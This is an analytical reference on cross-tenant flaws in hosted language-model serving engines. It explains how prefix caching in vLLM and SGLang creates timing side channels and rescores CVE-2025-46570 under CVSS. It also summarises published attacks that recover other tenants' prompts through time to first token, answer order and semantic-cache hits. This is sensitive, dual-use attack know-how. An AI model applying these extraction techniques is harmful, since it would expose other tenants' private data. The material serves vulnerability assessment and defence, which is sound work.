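# How cross-tenant flaws in hosted language model services are described and scored

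## How shared model services work and how CVSS scores a flaw

A hosted language model service runs a large language model on the provider's machines and answers requests that customers send over a network. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it one token at a time. Running the model takes expensive accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), so a provider seldom gives each customer a separate machine. Instead, many tenants (customers or users whose data should stay separate) share the same servers, memory and chips.

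When tenants share a model service in this way, one tenant may learn something about another's prompt, receive an answer that another's request has altered, or lose service because another has used up the hardware. When somebody finds such a flaw in software, it is normally recorded like any other software flaw, with a number from a CVE record and a severity score between 0 and 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, a March 2026 paper on risks to a healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that the score fits such flaws badly. They write that CVSS v3.1 "has no native way to represent" several behaviors of language model services, among them "multi-tenant inference artifacts".

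### Two requests on one server

Suppose staff at two tenants, a clinic and a law firm, use the same off-the-shelf tool to summarize documents. The tool puts the same instructions, about two thousand tokens long, before each document and sends the combined text as one prompt. A prompt from the clinic and one from the law firm reach the same server within a second of each other.

The server checks each tenant's access key, splits the text into tokens and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler decides which waiting requests run next. At this stage, the two tenants already share a queue for the same chip. With a shared queue, the provider does not have to keep a machine idle for a customer who sends nothing most of the day, but a tenant who submits a thousand contracts at once can lengthen everybody's wait.

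The scheduler sends requests to the accelerator in batches, and the chip processes each batch together. To produce one token, the chip has to read the model's weights, often many gigabytes, from its memory, and with a single request it spends much of each step waiting for them. In a batch, one reading of the weights serves every request, so up to a point twenty requests take little longer than one. Serving engines commonly rebuild the batch after every step, so when the law firm's summary ends, another tenant's request takes its slot. During a step, the clinic's numbers and the law firm's sit side by side in the same arrays, and only the engine's bookkeeping tracks which row belongs to which tenant.

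A request starts with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt. At every layer, it computes a key and a value for each token. These are lists of numbers that the model uses to find and draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones, an operation called attention. Prefill takes a lot of computation, so a very long prompt from the law firm can delay the clinic's next token. Queueing and prefill account for most of the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer.

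During decoding, which follows, the model produces one token at a time and appends each to the text before producing the next. Each new token depends on the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the engine stores these in the KV cache and computes only the newest token's at each step, instead of processing the entire text again. The cache takes up a lot of accelerator memory. Engines usually keep one pool for all running requests and allocate small blocks from it as the answers grow, which wastes less memory than reserving a fixed amount for each request. When the pool is full, the engine has to discard stored blocks or suspend a request, and the tenant affected may not be the one who filled the pool.

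The engine can also keep the clinic's blocks after the clinic has its answer. The same opening tokens give the same keys and values, so when the law firm's prompt begins with the same instructions, the engine can reuse what it computed for the clinic. This is prefix caching, and Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, sets out how the lookup works. The engine cuts a prompt into blocks of B tokens (16 by default in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine) and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content:

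```
h(0) = H(tokens of block 0)
h(j) = H(h(j−1), tokens of block j)
```

Because each fingerprint includes the previous one, a block matches only if all the text before it matches too. The law firm's request reuses the clinic's work up to the last complete block of common text, and the engine runs prefill only on the rest. The formula doesn't depend on who sent the tokens, so the clinic's instructions and the law firm's share the same cache entry unless the operator adds a value specific to each tenant.

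On an Nvidia A100 GPU running a seven-billion-parameter model, Addagada measured a TTFT of 149.6 milliseconds when the cache did not hold the prompt's 2,119-token prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when it did, a cut of 78 percent. Addagada also checked that the cache hit rate in the uncached runs stayed below 5 percent, since accidental hits would have skewed the comparison. On an Apple machine with different serving software, the cached time was about 9 percent of the uncached time. These ratios depend on the model, machine and prompt length, but any engine with prefix caching should show a gap on long prompts because it skips most of the prefill. A tenant can detect the gap by timing its own requests, which makes the cache a possible timing side channel, meaning that information could leak through how long an operation takes.

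These services also use other kinds of cache, which Addagada distinguishes by how they decide on a match. SGLang, another open-source engine, keeps prefixes in a tree and matches the longest common run of tokens, without rounding to 16-token blocks. Some applications and gateways store finished answers and return one when a new prompt equals an old one byte for byte. A semantic cache returns a stored answer when the new prompt is similar enough in meaning to an old one. Caches of finished answers skip the model, so they save more computation than a prefix cache, but a mistaken match returns a whole answer. Customers may also share hardware, when the provider runs a separate program for each of them on one physical accelerator.

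### What counts as a multi-tenant inference artifact

Nagaraja and Bahsi name the category once, without defining it, in a list that also contains runaway costs from floods of prompts and agents that call tools in endless loops. Their catalog of threats gives some idea of what the category covers. It includes a shared response cache that returns one user's stored answer to another because the system doesn't check whose answer it is, and a KV cache from which an outsider can extract parts of somebody else's text.

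To cover both, we provisionally define a multi-tenant inference artifact as an effect on one tenant's data, output or service that exists because several tenants' requests share state or hardware while a model runs.

The word "because" means that a flaw belongs to the class only if giving the affected tenant a private server would remove the effect. A model that recites a patient's record from its training data would do so on a private server too, so that leak falls outside the class; Nagaraja and Bahsi likewise distinguish it from leaks through sessions and caches. The test also excludes attacks that use a stolen access key, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. "While a model runs" excludes training and includes the queues and caches around the model. A malformed request that crashes the engine is one borderline case. It would crash a private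 server too, but there it would harm only the sender. On a shared server the other tenants also lose service, and that harm exists only because the server is shared.

The effects fall into three types, which correspond to the security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data leaks when the law firm finds out what the clinic asked. Output changes when something the law firm sent alters the clinic's summary. Service fails when the law firm's load or a crash keeps the clinic from getting an answer. Nagaraja and Bahsi make the same division in their healthcare case, with separate goals for manipulated clinical guidance, leaked health records and blocked access. One event can have more than one type of effect. For example, if the engine swaps two answers, the clinic's data has leaked and the law firm has received the wrong output.

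These leaks can happen without anyone meaning harm. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe "both accidental and adversarial disclosure" through session memory and cached inference. An attacker who times the cache chooses a target and repeats the attempt. When a bookkeeping error sends the clinic's summary to the law firm, nobody has chosen the victim or the recipient, and the law firm may never have tried anything. The clinic loses its data either way, but the difference matters more for scoring, because CVSS describes how a flaw leads to damage almost entirely through an attacker's position, effort and privileges. Whoever scores an accident therefore has to imagine an attacker who waits for it or provokes it.

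### CVE records and who writes the score

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a voluntary international program that catalogs publicly disclosed flaws. It gives each flaw an identifier and a public record so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes "conditions or behaviors" that allow the violation of a security policy, even an implicit one. An accidental leak can therefore qualify, because a service that promises to keep tenants apart has a policy that the leak violates.

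Under CVE rules, numbering authorities should not treat brute-force denial of service as a vulnerability, although they may treat a failure to build in common defenses against it as one. A flood of requests from one tenant that slows the service for everyone therefore usually doesn't lead to a CVE record, but a single crafted request that stops the engine can. In unclear cases, the CVE Program tells authorities to lean toward assigning an identifier so that people can discuss the issue under a common name.

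A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns a flaw's identifier and publishes its record. Many CNAs are suppliers of the affected product, while others are open-source projects, research groups or national response teams. The CNA whose remit fits best, often the supplier, has the first right to assign the identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the identifier. The record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference, but a CVSS score is optional.

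When a flaw has a score, the score comes with a CVSS vector, a string of metric values that anyone can use to recompute it. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, says that the organization maintaining the product, or a third party on its behalf, usually produces the base score. For open-source projects, much of this scoring happens on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. The person drafting an advisory there picks a severity from a menu or fills in the metrics in GitHub's CVSS calculator. GitHub is also a CNA, so it can assign the identifier.

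The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists all CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database and for years aimed to add its own score to each. In April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do this when the CNA had already supplied a score, though users can still request one. The maintainers' own score may now be the only one on record for a newly reported flaw in a serving engine.

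That judgment can affect many services, because they can all use the same engine. If several products are vulnerable because they contain the same code, the CVE rules allow a single identifier for all of them. For such shared components, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells the analyst to score the reasonable worst case among the ways people might use the code, and to state the assumptions where possible. Each product that embeds the code should then have its own score, but outsiders cannot check whether a given provider has calculated one.

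### The base metrics of CVSS v3.1

The base score is calculated from eight metrics that describe the flaw itself and stay the same over time and across installations. Two optional groups of metrics can adjust the result. Temporal metrics account for factors such as patches and available attack code, and environmental metrics account for the conditions at one organization. Published records typically give only the base metrics. The definitions below follow FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*. FIRST has since released version 4.0, which changes several of them.

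Attack Vector (AV) describes how close the attacker has to be to the target. Network means the attack works from beyond the local network, possibly from anywhere on the internet. Adjacent means the attacker must be on the same local network or in a similarly restricted zone. Local means the attacker uses read, write or execute access on the target system, or tricks a user into opening something harmful. Physical means the attacker must touch the device. An attack through a hosted service's public interface is a Network attack.

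Attack Complexity (AC) covers conditions beyond the attacker's control. It is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. It is High if the attacker must first invest some measurable effort, such as gathering details of the target's environment, repeatedly trying to win a race condition (a flaw that depends on exact timing), or getting into the network path between the victim and the server. According to a footnote, the amount of effort does not matter, so ten minutes of preparation and ten months are both scored High. The analyst also assumes that the attacker knows the default defenses, such as rate limits, and that the target runs in the vulnerable configuration, even if it depends on an option that few operators switch on.

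Privileges Required (PR) describes the access an attacker must have before the attack. None means the attacker needs no authorization, Low means they need an ordinary user's capabilities, and High means they need something like administrative control. User Interaction (UI) is Required if someone other than the attacker must take part, and None if the attacker can succeed alone. FIRST's definition also counts participation by a process that a user started.

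Scope (S) is the metric most relevant to tenants. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox, that controls which users and processes may reach which resources. Scope is Changed if a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, and Unchanged otherwise. FIRST's User Guide counts a flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker read files on the host as a change, because the host has its own authority. It does not count a web server crash, because the people who lose service are users, and "users are not considered components". Nor does it count exhausting a shared resource, such as disk space.

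Going by those examples, a flaw that lets the law firm see the clinic's prompt most likely leaves Scope Unchanged. One serving engine controls access for both tenants, so there is a single authority, even if the boundary between them looks firm to the clinic. Scope Changed would be easier to justify for a leak between two virtual machines on one GPU.

Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I) and Availability (A) measure the harm, each as High, Low or None:

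- Confidentiality is High if the attacker obtains everything the affected component holds, or a part whose disclosure does direct, serious damage. It is Low if the attacker gets some restricted information but cannot control which, or if the amount or kind is limited, and the disclosure does no direct, serious damage.
- Integrity concerns the trustworthiness of data, and works the same way for modification: High for a total loss of protection or for serious changes, Low for limited changes or ones whose consequences the attacker cannot control.
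- Availability concerns the service itself. It is High if the attacker can shut legitimate users out completely or cause a serious partial outage, and Low if performance merely drops or service comes and goes.

The analyst should count only the harm that the attack adds, and should go no further than an outcome they are confident the attacker can reach. The three impact values, for confidentiality, integrity and availability, describe harm to the vulnerable component when Scope is Unchanged, and to either the vulnerable or the impacted component, whichever suffers more, when Scope is Changed.

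### From the vector to a number

FIRST assigns each value a weight. Privileges Required has two sets of weights, because requiring privileges lowers the score less when the damage extends beyond the component's own authority.

| Metric | Weights, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| AV | 0.2 for Physical, 0.55 for Local, 0.62 for Adjacent, 0.85 for Network |
| AC | 0.44 for High, 0.77 for Low |
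| PR with Scope Unchanged | 0.27 for High, 0.62 for Low, 0.85 for None |
| PR with Scope Changed | 0.5 for High, 0.68 for Low, 0.85 for None |
| UI | 0.62 for Required, 0.85 for None |
| C, I and A (each) | 0 for None, 0.22 for Low, 0.56 for High |

The formulas, which NIST reproduces in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, combine the weights into an impact part and an exploitability part. ISS is the impact sub-score:

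```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Scope Unchanged
  Impact     = 6.42 × ISS
  Base score = Roundup( min( Impact + Exploitability, 10 ) )

Scope Changed
  Impact     = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
  Base score = Roundup( min( 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10 ) )
```

If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. The Roundup function rounds scores up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

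Suppose a tenant with an ordinary account can reliably read a limited part of other tenants' prompts over the internet, without any action by another user. The vector combines AV:N, AC:L, PR:L and UI:N with S:U, C:L, I:N and A:N. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. ISS is 0.22, so Impact is 1.41. Their sum, 4.25, rounds up to a base score of 4.3. Changing one or two of these judgments changes the score as follows.

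| Judgment | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.3 | Medium |
| Attack Complexity High | 3.1 | Low |
| Scope Changed | 5.0 | Medium |
| Confidentiality High | 6.5 | Medium |
| Confidentiality High and Scope Changed | 7.7 | High |

With Scope Unchanged, a flaw that damages only one of the three properties cannot score above 7.5, even if anyone on the internet can exploit it at will. If the attacker needs an account, as tenants of paid services do, the maximum is 6.5, which is below the 7.0 needed for a High rating. A flaw that only leaks data from one customer to another on a shared engine therefore cannot rate High if the analyst leaves Scope Unchanged, even if it exposes every prompt on the server.

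FIRST's working group based the weights on its own severity ratings of real vulnerabilities, not on measured losses. It assigned metric values and severity groups to the vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula's parameters until the results roughly agreed with its ratings. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5 from the intended severity level. In the example, a changed Scope adds 0.7 points, which is not much more than the accepted deviation.

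### Severity is not risk

A base score measures a flaw's severity, assuming the attacker has already found it, and does not estimate how likely an attack is. FIRST added wording to version 3.1 to stress this, because people were using base scores where they needed a fuller assessment, and the User Guide warns that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk". FIRST also lists considerations that lie outside CVSS, including monetary losses, threats to life and the number of customers on a product line. Leaving out the number of customers is a large omission for a shared service, because a flaw that exposes two tenants to each other can have the same vector and score as one that exposes two million.

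## The vLLM prompt-cache timing leak and its score of 2.6

On May 29, 2025, GitHub published CVE-2025-46570, a record of the difference in response time that prefix caching creates in vLLM. The record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), lists every version before 0.9.0 as affected and gives the flaw a CVSS v3.1 score of 2.6, which is Low. The flaw depends on tenants sharing a server, because the cache on a private server would hold only the attacker's own prompts.

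### How a faster answer reveals a prompt

Suppose the clinic's tool sends its fixed instructions first, then a line with the patient's name and date of birth, then the document. The engine caches this text in blocks. Someone at the law firm uses the same tool, so they know the instructions. They send them with a guessed patient line and measure the time to the first token. If the guess is right, one more block matches and the engine skips the prefill for it, so the answer starts slightly sooner. The attacker learns only whether the guess matched and never sees the clinic's text.

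The timing difference can be small. Addagada's saving of 116.8 milliseconds came from a prefix of 2,119 tokens, so one block of 16 tokens would save about 0.9 milliseconds if every token contributed equally. The saving is larger if fixed text follows the guessed part, because a correct guess then lets the later blocks match too. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports larger timing differences for larger models and longer matches, and no visible difference on a busy server.

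Response times vary from one request to the next, so a single measurement is not enough to tell a cache match from a miss. *Mirage* (2026) treats the attacker's task as telling apart two distributions of TTFT, a faster one for matches and a slower one for misses. The attack's success depends on how much the two overlap.

### The advisory's measurements

OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, the vLLM project's advisory as it appears in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports a test of this overlap. The testers ran vLLM 0.5.1 on one Nvidia A100 with a compressed version of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model. They kept the default settings except for the block size (the advisory calls blocks "chunks"), which they set to two tokens. They then compared response times for cache hits and misses:

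| Length of matching prefix | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.571 |
| 8 tokens | 0.99 |

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, the testers pick a cut-off time and call every faster response a hit. They plot the share of real hits they catch against the share of misses they wrongly call hits, and repeat this for every possible cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 means every hit is faster than every miss.

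The advisory presents 0.571 as evidence that an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses even with a one-token prefix. That is generous, since a hit would be faster than a miss only 57 times in 100. A usable signal from one token would be surprising, because current vLLM caches only full blocks and one token does not fill a two-token block. The result for eight tokens, or four full blocks, is much stronger.

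Even with an AUC of 0.99, the attacker can be wrong more than 1 percent of the time. If both sets of times followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would put their averages about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would misjudge 5 percent of hits and 5 percent of misses. An attacker who tried 100 wrong names and one right one could expect about five false alarms along with the real match. The attacker also can't simply repeat a doubtful test, because the first attempt puts the guessed text into the cache and a second would match it.

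The advisory does not state how many requests the testers timed or how busy the server was. The small blocks also make guessing easier than usual. With vLLM's default block size of 16 tokens, an attacker has to guess all 16 tokens in a block correctly before a cache hit can speed up the response.

### Calculating the score by hand

The published vector combines AV:N, AC:H, PR:L and UI:R with S:U, C:L, I:N and A:N. In words, an attacker with an ordinary account can reach the service over the network, must overcome some obstacle, and needs another user to take part. The harm stays within one security authority and consists of a limited loss of confidentiality. With FIRST's weights, this gives:

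```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62   = 1.18
ISS            = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.22
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.22                        = 1.41
Base score     = Roundup(1.18 + 1.41)               = 2.6
```

The weight 0.62 appears twice because Privileges Required Low and User Interaction Required happen to have the same weight when Scope is Unchanged.

GitHub, the numbering authority, supplied the vector. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570*, an entry for the company's own customers, has the same vector and marks it as preliminary. NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025) has no v4.0 assessment from NIST. Neither the advisory nor the CVE record explains why the scorer chose these values, so anyone checking them has to use FIRST's definitions.

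### Did the victim take part?

User Interaction is the weakest of the choices. Taken literally, FIRST's definition covers the clinic because it includes a "user-initiated process". The clinic's staff start a process on the server when they send a prompt, and the cache contains nothing of theirs unless they send one.

The literal reading is too broad. It would apply to almost any leak of user data, since somebody has to enter data before anyone can steal it. Analysts do not normally score such leaks that way. FIRST's User Guide gives a stored SQL injection flaw in MySQL, a database program, the value None, although users or their software put the data in the database. In FIRST's example of required interaction, the attack can succeed only while an administrator is installing an application. In the vLLM case, the clinic's staff use the service for its intended purpose, without opening a file,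 following a link or making a mistake.

For comparison, Red Hat's *CVE-2017-5753* covers one variant of Spectre, a well-known hardware flaw in which an attacker uses timing to read data that a processor handled while guessing which instructions would come next. Red Hat and the National Vulnerability Database both set User Interaction to None. They disagreed about Attack Complexity and Scope but gave almost the same scores, 5.5 and 5.6.

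None is therefore the better User Interaction value for the vLLM flaw, and it raises the score from 2.6 to 3.1. Other scorers still require interaction in their CVSS v4.0 vectors. Cybersecurity Help's *Information Exposure Through Timing Discrepancy in vLLM* (2026) sets the metric to Active, and Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46570 vllm* sets it to Passive.

### The other values

Attack Complexity High is easier to defend. The attacker does not control how busy the server is, or how soon the engine discards the clinic's blocks to make room for others. A large service runs many servers, and the attacker's request must also reach one that holds the right blocks. FIRST counts conditions like these as High. Low requires repeatable success, though, which is plausible on a quiet server with a long match, and Addagada points out that checking one specific value takes only one request. The need to know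 the tool's instructions in advance doesn't raise the complexity, because FIRST excludes detailed knowledge of the vulnerable component from the metric.

FIRST also tells analysts to keep user interaction out of Attack Complexity. In this attack, the victim must have used the service recently enough for the blocks to remain in the cache. An analyst who rates Attack Complexity High for that reason should not count it again as User Interaction.

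A Privileges Required rating of Low suits a hosted service with customer accounts and matches Red Hat's description, which specifies user-level access. A server that an operator exposes directly to the internet may be easier to reach. vLLM's *Security* guide for operators says that some routes for running the model accept requests without a key even if the operator has set one, and it recommends putting another server in front to block those routes. If the attack required neither privileges nor user interaction, the score would be 3.7.

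Scope Unchanged follows from the User Guide if the serving engine is the only authority that separates tenants. An analyst could argue for Changed because vLLM has no built-in way to represent tenants such as a clinic or a law firm. In many services, a separate gateway checks each customer's identity and data permissions, while the engine receives only text. The leak would then expose data that the gateway is supposed to protect. But FIRST treats supporting components that serve a single application as part of that application's security scope, and a gateway that exists only for this service could fall under that rule. The argument for Changed is stronger if the tenants' prompts come from separate applications, each with its own access control. Even then, the User Guide requires an effect on a component under another authority, but the attacker has read a copy held by the engine.

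A Confidentiality rating of Low also fits, because each test gives the attacker only a yes or a no, even though the attacker chooses what to ask about. The rating would be High only if a confirmed guess did direct, serious damage by itself. A guess could do that if it confirmed that a particular person's name appeared in a cancer clinic's prompt, but not if it confirmed only that somebody used a common set of instructions.

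FIRST's rule is to score shared components for the reasonable worst case, which supports a High rating because a medical service is a reasonable use of vLLM. But the analyst must also be confident that an attacker can achieve that outcome, and the advisory's tests do not show anyone recovering a medical prompt.

### Rescoring the flaw

The alternative scores below are this reference's own calculations with FIRST's formula. Each row needs a different set of facts.

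| Changes to the official vector | Score | Rating | Facts the reading needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | Low | The victim's ordinary use of the service counts as taking part in the attack. |
| UI:N | 3.1 | Low | Ordinary use does not count as taking part. |
| UI:N, S:C | 3.5 | Low | In addition, the exposed data belongs to a component under a different security authority. |
| AC:L, UI:N, C:H | 6.5 | Medium | Ordinary use does not count, the attacker can expect repeatable success, and a confirmed guess does serious damage. |
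| AC:L, UI:N, S:C, C:H | 7.7 | High | All the facts for 6.5 hold, and the data is under a different authority. |

The step from 3.1 to 6.5 requires two changes. Changing Attack Complexity to Low alone gives 4.3, the score of the hypothetical leak in the previous section, and changing Confidentiality to High alone gives 5.3. A score of 6.5 is justified only if both ratings apply to the same attack. An attacker trying to reconstruct a clinic's unknown notes might do serious damage but would be unlikely to succeed every time. The score better fits an attacker who already knows the form of the prompt, has one name to check, and can count on a quiet server and a clear difference in timing.

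A score of 3.1 requires the fewest extra assumptions. A score of 6.5 can be right for a particular service, and its operator should know whether it is. A score of 7.7 also depends on a disputed interpretation of Scope, which accounts for the additional 1.2 points.

### An optional fix

The CVE record describes the flaw as patched in version 0.9.0 and links to pull request 17045, a proposed change to vLLM's code. The contributor dr75 (2025) opened it on April 23, 2025, and a maintainer merged it a week later, about a month before the CVE record appeared. The patch lets a request include a text value named `cache_salt`. The engine adds this salt to the fingerprint of the first block:

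```
h(0) = H(salt, tokens of block 0)
```

Since the fingerprints are chained, the salt changes all the later ones too. If the clinic and the law firm use different salts, their fingerprints differ even when their prompts are identical, so neither can reuse the other's blocks. A reviewer asked how much the salt would add, given that vLLM already started its fingerprints from a random number that changed at every launch. That number is the same for all tenants on a running server, so identical prompts from different tenants would still have matching fingerprints without the salt.

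The engine uses a salt only if the request contains one. In the design proposal for the patch, *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, dr75 wrote that requests without a salt would keep sharing one global cache, and called this the "status quo". vLLM's current documentation, *Automatic Prefix Caching*, still describes salting as optional and per request. The patch also covered only V1, the newer of vLLM's two engines. The older V0 engine returned an error when a request included a salt, so operators still using V0 could not isolate tenants this way.

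Making the salt optional avoids extra computation. With one salt per tenant, the engine must compute the same two thousand tokens of instructions separately for the clinic and the law firm. vLLM's documentation says the protection comes "without compromising performance", but dr75's proposal acknowledges that a single salt practically ends large-scale reuse if the operator wants to protect small groups. The proposal therefore included a second design with a separate salt for each part of a prompt, so that tenants could share the instructions and keep the rest separate. The pull request implemented only the single-salt design.

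Version 0.9.0 fixes this flaw only in the sense that it makes isolation possible. Upgrading from 0.8.5 does not turn isolation on. Either the client must send a salt with each request, or the provider must add one for each customer, as dr75's proposal suggests. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), last modified in July 2026, still lists 0.9.0 as the fixed version. A scanner that compares version numbers with such a record will flag a private 0.8.5 server with a single tenant but pass a 0.9.0 server on which a hundred tenants share one unsalted cache.

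Under FIRST's rules, however, vLLM 0.9.0 and later versions should get the same base score as the versions that the record lists as affected. These later versions include 0.26.0, in which Addagada measured the timing gap. Analysts score the vulnerable configuration if it is reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if it deliberately disables security features or goes against the vendor's documented guidance. Running vLLM without a salt does neither, since the documentation describes the salt as optional and recent versions have prefix caching on by default, according to the blog post *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*.

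Salting can fail even when an operator has turned it on. Some services connect several engines to a shared store so that one server can reuse blocks another has computed. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three of the connectors that link vLLM to such stores and found that none passed the salt on. In their test with vLLM 0.9.2, an attacker without the victim's salt could still pick the victim's prompt out of 100 candidates 93 percent of the time.

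The optional environmental metrics in CVSS can record these differences. An operator who gives each tenant a secret salt, and has checked that every cache uses it, can set Modified Confidentiality to None, which lowers the score for that installation to 0. Upgrading alone does not justify changing the score of 2.6.

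## How the attacker's goal and the server's load change the difficulty

The vLLM record rates Attack Complexity as High. Published experiments support that rating for some attacks on shared caches and contradict it for others. The difficulty depends on what the attacker wants to learn and how much other work the server is doing.

### Three early attacks

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tried to steal system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. They attacked their own chatbot, which ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SGLang. They estimated that each additional matching token shortens this model's prefill by about 0.45 milliseconds. A single timing identified 88 percent of matches but mistook 10 percent of misses for matches. When they timed each guess ten times and required more than five fast responses,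 they identified 99 percent of matches and mistook 0.3 percent of misses for matches.

Before timing a guess again, an attacker has to clear the earlier copy of it from the cache, which also removes the victim's text. If that text is a chatbot's system prompt, the attacker can put it back by sending the chatbot any ordinary message. Someone who wants a clinic's prompt about one patient would have to wait for the clinic to send it again.

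A second language model, trained on similar prompts, proposed each next token, and the attack needed about 111 requests per recovered token. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 89.0 percent, but this is not the share of prompts they recovered in full. From the 100 of 200 targets where the attack got furthest, they recovered about 12 tokens on average, and the longest piece was 81 tokens.

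*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries to recover what users type into a form whose template the attacker knows. Its experiments simulated a medical consultation service on vLLM 0.6.2, with fields such as age, disease history and symptoms. Software trained on doctor-patient conversations guessed likely values one field at a time. The main test allowed five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and 250,000 tokens of cache.

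Within these limits, the best method for each target recovered the exact disease entry in 62 percent of cases, the exact symptoms in 13.5 percent and the whole form in 12.5 percent. Without the limits, one method recovered the whole form in 49 percent of cases, but it took an average of about 500,000 attempts and more than 21 hours. The attacker also doesn't learn whose form it was, which Zheng and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

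*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of the answers instead of their timing. SGLang's default scheduler served waiting requests with longer cached prefixes first, so it answered a correct guess before the wrong ones. On one A100 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, PromptPeek recovered all or part of a user's input in 99 percent of cases when the attacker knew the template. The rate was 98 percent for recovering the template when the attacker knew the input, and 95 percent when the attacker had no prior knowledge. In one example with a known template, 60 requests were enough to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. PromptPeek would not work on a server that takes requests in order of arrival, although the timing difference would remain.

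Song's and Zheng's groups also attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. A match returns a stored answer within a fraction of a second, while a miss can take several seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. The hard part is asking a question close enough to the victim's. Song's group tested whether somebody had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. It detected 81.4 percent of such prompts with one request and 95.4 percent with five. With five requests, however, 15.2 percent of prompts about the same person and a different illness also produced a match. Zheng's group recovered the meaning of 43 to 100 percent of legal questions, depending on the area of law.

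### From 10^83 guesses to one

These success rates measure different things, and Addagada explains why. The type of cache determines what the attacker learns from one request:

| Cache | What one request can reveal | What separates tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Block prefix cache, as in vLLM | How many complete blocks match from the start | A salt in the fingerprints |
| Prefix tree, as in SGLang | How many tokens match from the start | A separate tree for each tenant |
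| Exact-response cache | Whether the cache holds this exact prompt | A salt in the lookup key |
| Semantic cache | Whether the cache holds a similar enough prompt | A separate search index for each tenant |

The number of requests an attacker needs depends on the goal, which may be to reconstruct unknown text, identify the right prompt from a list of candidates, or confirm one specific value. Identifying a prompt takes at most about one request per candidate. An attacker who can confirm one value can repeat the check for every name on a list.

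Addagada works out the two extremes for a vLLM block of 16 tokens and a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. An attacker who knows nothing about the block has to get all 16 tokens right at once:

```
Unknown free text:               152,000^16 ≈ 10^83 candidates
Eight-digit account number
in a known template:             10^8 candidates
One known account number
in a known template:             1 request
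```

In the last case, the attacker builds the whole block from the template and the number they want to check. Whether an attack on the same cache with the same settings is practical or impractical therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Larger blocks make free text harder to guess, but they do not stop an attacker from checking a value they already have.

The figure of 10^83 is too high for ordinary prose because it is calculated as if every sequence of tokens were equally likely. If a language model gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would produce the right 16-token block about once in 65,536 tries. Song's group simulated a cache that shares text only in units of several tokens. The share of tokens they recovered fell from 91.5 percent with single tokens to 49.0 percent with units of four, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471, a much smaller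 increase than the vocabulary size alone would suggest. However, neither Song's nor Wu's group tested free text against 16-token blocks, where a predictor has to be right 16 times in a row.

For the single request to work, the attacker must also know everything before the field and everything after it up to the end of the block. If the clinic's patient line shares a block with the first words of a document, the attacker needs those words as well as the patient's name. At the 5,000 requests a minute that Zheng's group allowed, searching 10,000 possible account numbers takes two minutes, and searching 100 million takes two weeks. If the timing test wrongly accepts 0.3 percent of misses, a search through 10,000 numbers also produces about 30 false matches.

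Addagada describes two of the earlier attacks incorrectly. Song's group tested token recovery only on SGLang and reports 89.0 percent success, not the 100 percent on vLLM and SGLang that Addagada cites. Wu's group used the order of the answers in PromptPeek, but Addagada describes the attack as a comparison of response times.

Addagada measured the timing gap on real hardware and found that it was smaller with a shorter prefix. On the A100, the time to first token was 149.6 milliseconds uncached and 32.8 cached for a 2,119-token prefix, compared with 104.1 and 38.7 for a 1,447-token prefix. All four times come from the server's internal counters, so they leave out the network delays that a real attacker would face.

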